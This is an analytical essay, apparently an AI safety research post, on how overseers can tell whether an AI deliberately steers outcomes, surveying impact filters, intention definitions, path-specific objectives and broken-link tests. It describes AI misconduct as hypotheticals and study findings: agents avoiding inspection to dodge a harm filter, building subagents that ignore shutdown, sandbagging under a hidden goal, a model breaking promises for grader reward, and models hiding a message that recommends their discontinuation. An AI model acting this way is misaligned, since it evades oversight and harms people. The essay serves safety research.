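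One proposal is for designers to define the AI's probability estimates abstractly rather than as the output of a particular part of the machine, because the AI could physically alter that part. Even a good definition might leave something out. If the AI processes its observations before passing them to the forecasting part, it could change the forecasts by changing the processing. It might also estimate probabilities implicitly somewhere else and act on those.

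The method of Richens and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it infers an agent's model from its choices, without having to find the right component. But it assumes that the agent actually pursues each goal people give it. An agent with a hidden goal could deliberately choose badly in the tests about weather, and the recovered model would then leave out some of what the agent knew.

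### Choosing not to look

An agent may also gain by staying ignorant. Suppose it can cool a building cheaply, but the cheap method has a 1% chance of flooding a nearby valley, and the filter excludes any harm with a probability below 2%. A free inspection would reveal whether the flood will happen. If the agent learns that it will, the flood becomes foreseeable and the agent has to use the expensive method. If it never inspects, it can always use the cheap one. An agent that never inspects will cause about ten floods over 1,000 similar projects.

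This agent is careless, but it isn't steering. If it wanted a flood, refusing to inspect would leave the chance at 1%. It could instead build a subagent told to find the sites where the cheap method causes a flood, use that method there and never report back. The agent wouldn't know where the floods would happen, but it would expect more of them, so a filter that covers the number of floods would count its decision to build the subagent.

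The designers could deal with carelessness by replacing the agent's actual beliefs with the probabilities its evidence supports, a distinction Greaves draws for people. They would have to include evidence the agent could easily have gathered, such as the result of the free inspection. The more evidence they include, the closer this standard comes to that of an ideal reasoner who knows everything, so they would have to decide how much effort the agent must make to gather evidence.

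### Poison with unknown victims

Arbital's objection to the patch concerns harm that is certain even though nobody knows who will suffer it, such as a poison that will kill 100 random residents of a city of a million. The AI can foresee the number of deaths but not who will die, so the natural reply is to add the city's death toll to the filter's variables.

Whether the filter then detects the poison depends on how it compares deaths. Suppose about 25 people die in the city on an ordinary day, give or take 5. If the poison kills 100 people in one day, that day's total rises to about 125, far outside the normal range. If it kills them over a year, the yearly total rises from roughly 9,000 to 9,100, but chance alone typically moves that total by about 95. A filter that compares the expected number of deaths with and without the poison finds 100 extra in both cases. One that checks whether the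 total leaves its usual range could miss the slow poison.

An AI might also change who dies without changing how many. If chance picks the new victims, this is an ordinary butterfly effect. But if the AI shifts deaths onto its opponents, deaths in that group rise while the total stays the same. The designers can't list every group an AI might single out, because a million residents form 2 to the power of a million groups. They can catch deliberate steering by checking only the outcomes that matter to the AI's goal, provided they can find out what that goal is, but to catch careless harm such as the poison, they need to check the outcomes that matter to people.

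Adding the death toll to the filter creates another problem. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that has to cure cancer with little impact also acts to keep the yearly number of deaths the same, because the lives saved by the cure are a foreseeable change. To prevent this, the designers have to treat saved lives differently from lost ones, and Arbital acknowledges that deciding which changes are acceptable depends on human values.

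Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure that may avoid some of this difficulty. The AI would list the large effects it foresees, in order of size, and ask its operators about them before acting. The operators would see both the lives saved by the cure and the 100 deaths from the poison, and would decide which to allow.

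## Defining influence by what the agent's choices respond to

Influence can be defined by whether the agent acted as it did because of an effect, rather than by who could have foreseen the effect. An effect then counts as the agent's influence if the agent would have chosen differently had its actions led elsewhere. A butterfly would flap the same way wherever the storm ended up, but an AI that sends a hurricane toward a port by moving a little air would move the air differently if that movement sent the storm out to sea. Overseers who use this definition don't have to match the AI's weather forecasts, but they must find out how the AI would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

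### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents in general. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

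Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right but slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, a mouse that learns this from repeated trials will start going left, because left now gives it the 0.7 chance. They propose this kind of adaptation as a test of whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way or only incidentally.

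Suppose the rule of the one-bit model changes so that the hurricane hits if the agent's bit matches the hidden coin instead of differing from it. An agent that knows the coin and wants the hurricane will start matching the coin as soon as it learns of the change, while a butterfly will behave as before.

A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

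### Control incentives and intentions

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a related idea, the *instrumental control incentive*. Take an agent that acts as well as it can, and imagine that some variable X has the value it would have had after a different action d, while the agent's real action still has all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this substitution changes the utility it can expect:

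E[U | X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U].

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent has observed, and the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy. In the one-bit model, let the utility be 1 if the hurricane hits and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that has seen the coin expects 1, but would expect 0 if the hurricane behaved as though the agent had chosen the other bit. It therefore has an incentive to control the hurricane. However much it wants a hurricane, an agent that hasn't seen the coin expects 1/2 either way, so it has no such incentive.

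The definition leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy has. In a causal diagram, an incentive to control X is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to the agent's utility. Such a chain exists in the data-centre example, where hurricanes over industrial nations cut emissions and make cooling easier. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

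An incentive comes from the agent's situation, while an intention explains a particular choice. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. To check this, one fixes the outcomes O at the values that the chosen action a gives them, and compares a with an alternative a′:

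EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be after a).

EU stands for expected utility. If the inequality holds, and no smaller set of outcomes would make it hold, then the agent did a in order to affect O.

Defining influence by intention still requires choosing a baseline, because what an agent counts as intending can depend on which alternatives one considers. In one example, a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1 point and loses 1 point for the trouble of running a programme. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for 8 points, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for 6. The philanthropist chooses programme 1. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be better, at 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 points, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intended to help only schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the choice changes only when both the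 schools and the clinics are guaranteed. The definition then implies that the philanthropist intended to help both, which is the more natural answer.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct another flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which can imply that an agent intends something it can't influence, as long as this is the best thing that could happen. Ward and colleagues require the agent to believe that its decision makes the difference, and they let an intention apply in some circumstances and not others. Their example is a spy who can see where the mines are and signals enemy submarines toward them. The spy intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. If a signal gets lost and a submarine happens to choose the mined side, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to go there. An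 agent that fits its bit to a hidden coin resembles the spy, because both choose whichever action suits the facts, without favouring one action overall.

### Not trying to change something

An impact penalty tells an agent to avoid changing the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, would tell it not to *try* to change certain parts of the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, as a person's political beliefs may be. A *path-specific objective* gives the agent no credit for anything it achieves by way of the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

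U(a, with Z as it would be after ā).

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward for each plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains the agent nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. An agent told to keep the person's position unchanged might prevent them from walking away.

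The data centre's designers would evaluate every cooling plan as though storms had followed the paths they would have taken under ordinary cooling. The AI would then gain nothing by sending hurricanes to industrial nations. It would also have no reason to calm the atmosphere, whereas an AI penalised for disturbing the weather might have one.

In general, designers can't measure path-specific effects over several steps by experiment, so they need a simulation or strong assumptions. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a crude estimate of Z removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. Storm tracks drawn at random from past records would meet this condition, so nobody would have to predict the actual storms.

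An agent that isn't trying to move storms will still move them, so Farquhar and colleagues consider their method safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it. Weather seems fairly stable, because an accidental push is about as likely to save a town as to destroy one, but users' tastes may not be. In a simulation of content recommendation, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But preferences drifted even with random recommendations, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

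The method also applies to shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that an AI can lack any incentive to influence the shutdown instruction and still create subagents that ignore it. A path-specific version does better because the AI plans for the instruction to arrive, so it has a reason to avoid creating such subagents. But it still has no reason to keep the person who gives the instruction properly informed.

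### Breaking the link

To test whether an agent's knowledge affects an outcome, we can replace its choices with random ones that have the same frequencies but don't depend on what it knows. If the outcome becomes more or less likely, the agent was steering it.

Write i for what the agent knows, a for its action and o for the outcome. With the link intact, the probability of the outcome is

Σ P(i) · P(a | i) · P(o | a, i),

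where the sum runs over every combination of i and a. Breaking the link changes only the middle term:

Σ P(i) · P(a) · P(o | a, i).

In the one-bit model, an agent that knows how the fair coin landed chooses each bit half the time, and the hurricane always hits. If random bits replace its choices, the hurricane hits half the time, so the agent fails the test. A coin-flipper passes because its bits are already random, and the hurricane hits half the time either way. The agent and the coin-flipper choose each bit equally often, so the difference must come from the agent's use of what it knows.

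Researchers have used similar operations for other purposes. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) measures the strength of a causal arrow by cutting it and replacing the input it carried with random values drawn at their usual frequencies. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) compares how well a system survives with and without its correlations with its surroundings. Hurricanes, like rocks, score low on that measure because they make little use of information to keep going.

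Everitt and colleagues also discuss removing an information link, but they then let the agent choose the best policy it can without the information. Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control likewise compares the best results with and without information. This comparison can give a different number from the broken-link test. Suppose the coin lands on 0 in 70% of cases. An agent that sees the coin can make the hurricane hit every time. Without seeing it, the agent does best by always choosing 1, which succeeds 70% of the time, so the information raises its success rate by 30 percentage points. The broken-link test instead replaces the informed agent's choices with random bits that have the same frequencies, 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in 30%. These bits succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the test gives a difference of 42 points.

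The test can miss an agent that exploits the same coin's bias. An agent that always chooses 1, because it has learned that the coin favours 0, gets its hurricane 70% of the time. Its action never varies, so breaking the link changes nothing and the agent passes. Kenton and colleagues' test would catch this agent, because the agent would have learned to choose 0 if the rule had been reversed.

### Cooling, aimed hurricanes and successors

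In the data-centre example, about one of the year's ten hurricanes hits the industrial coast under ordinary cooling. If random fan settings replace the AI's choices, that number stays at about one, but the servers overheat. The AI is therefore steering the servers' temperature and only disturbing the weather. If the AI instead aims all ten hurricanes at the industrial coast, switching to random fan settings reduces the number that hit it from ten to about one.

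The test also separates the three kinds of successor. When an AI designs a successor, its output includes working code, which would not run if it were replaced with random characters of the same frequencies, so the AI was steering. If the AI's network traffic accidentally changed a laboratory's training run, replacing that traffic with random traffic of the same frequencies would not change the odds of any of the successor's traits, so the AI was not steering.

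For a selected successor, the result depends on which feature is tested. Suppose the AI's choice made a one-in-a-million trait nearly certain. Breaking the link returns the trait's probability to one in a million, but the laboratory gets a capable new model either way, so the AI steered the trait but not the successor's existence or general ability. A shutdown rule based on this test would have to specify whether steering one trait is enough to bring the whole system under the shutdown order.

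### Fixed policies, missing models and careless harm

Many AI systems stop learning once training ends. Kenton and colleagues say that the resulting fixed policy generally isn't an agent by their definition, because it can't adapt to a change in the consequences of its actions. The training process did the adapting, so an investigator has to ask what policy the same training would have produced in a different world. This is a problem for a shutdown rule, because the system that people want to stop may not count as an agent, while the training process that does count may have ended long ago. The broken-link test works better for fixed policies. If a policy learned during training to choose its bit according to a sensor, the test detects that dependence even if the policy can no longer learn.

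Both tests require knowing what would have happened after actions that nobody took. This is easy for a coin and a bit, but for the weather it takes a very good simulation or many trials. Suppose an AI raises the share of storms that hit the industrial coast from 10% to 12%. To distinguish this from luck with reasonable confidence, investigators would need to observe about 2,000 storms with the link intact and 2,000 with it broken, which would take 400 years at ten storms a year. Influence over a successor is even harder to test, because the successor is trained only once.

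Even a perfect test of intention would miss harm that the agent foresees but doesn't care about. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. Bob knows the car will burn, but he would light the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. By the same reasoning, an AI whose cooling system poisons a river isn't trying to poison it, even if the AI is certain that this will happen.

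Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with such cases through a separate measure of blame. It starts with how much the action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, and reduces the blame if the alternative had serious drawbacks of its own. They allow the probabilities to be those the agent *should* have had, so a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug doesn't escape blame by sincerely believing it was safe. This part of their theory compares forecasts, so a definition based on intention would need to be combined with one based on predictability to cover careless harm.

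### Testing intentions in AI models

Carey and Everitt defined safe shutdown by behaviour rather than intention, partly because behaviour is easier to test. Ward and colleagues, however, tried to infer GPT-4's intentions from its answers. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that the purpose of the first answer was to get help.

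In another example, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about. An investigator has to change the situation to guarantee an outcome, and that change may affect the model in other ways.

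In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs instead, to test whether models do what their developers want or whatever they think the grader (the automated process that scores their answers) will reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were swapped. Then they gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

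Two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training differed in how often they broke the promise. The copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing the task broke it 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the later version's beliefs about the grader affected its choices, and that the effect grew during training.

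The same method might avoid the need for a model of the atmosphere. Researchers could teach one copy of an AI that a certain fan setting sends storms toward a city, and another copy that the same setting sends them out to sea. If the copies then chose different settings, the AI would be responding to where it thought the storms would go. Neither belief has to be true, but each copy has to accept the one it is taught, which may be difficult if the AI already forecasts the weather well. The copies also must not realise they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because models can recognise this as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluator wants.

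Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found less sensitivity to consequences in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They gave 23 language models opportunities to do things people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features across 11 settings and more than 600,000 trials. One feature, whether the forbidden action would achieve its aim, had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. However, they don't know whether the models noticed the difference, which was often subtler than the other changes. Højmark and colleagues trained the relevant belief into their models, which may be one reason they found a much larger effect.

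Daniel Filan, who devised the data-centre tests, has been most enthusiastic about looking inside the system. Filan hopes that transparency techniques could reveal when an AI is deliberately optimising for a part of the world that people don't want it to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. Such an inspection would catch an AI that aims storms but not one that merely disturbs the weather. But Filan thinks this may require several philosophical advances in understanding how a thought refers to something in the world, as well as a better account of what optimisation is.

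*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama and Gemma models in which researchers located the internal representations of two competing beliefs. When they amplified the belief that the model had not acted on, its decision consistently shifted toward it. So at least some of the beliefs that researchers can find inside a model also drive what it does. But they knew which two beliefs to look for, whereas someone inspecting an AI for steering might not know whether to look for beliefs about a hurricane, a share price or a successor.
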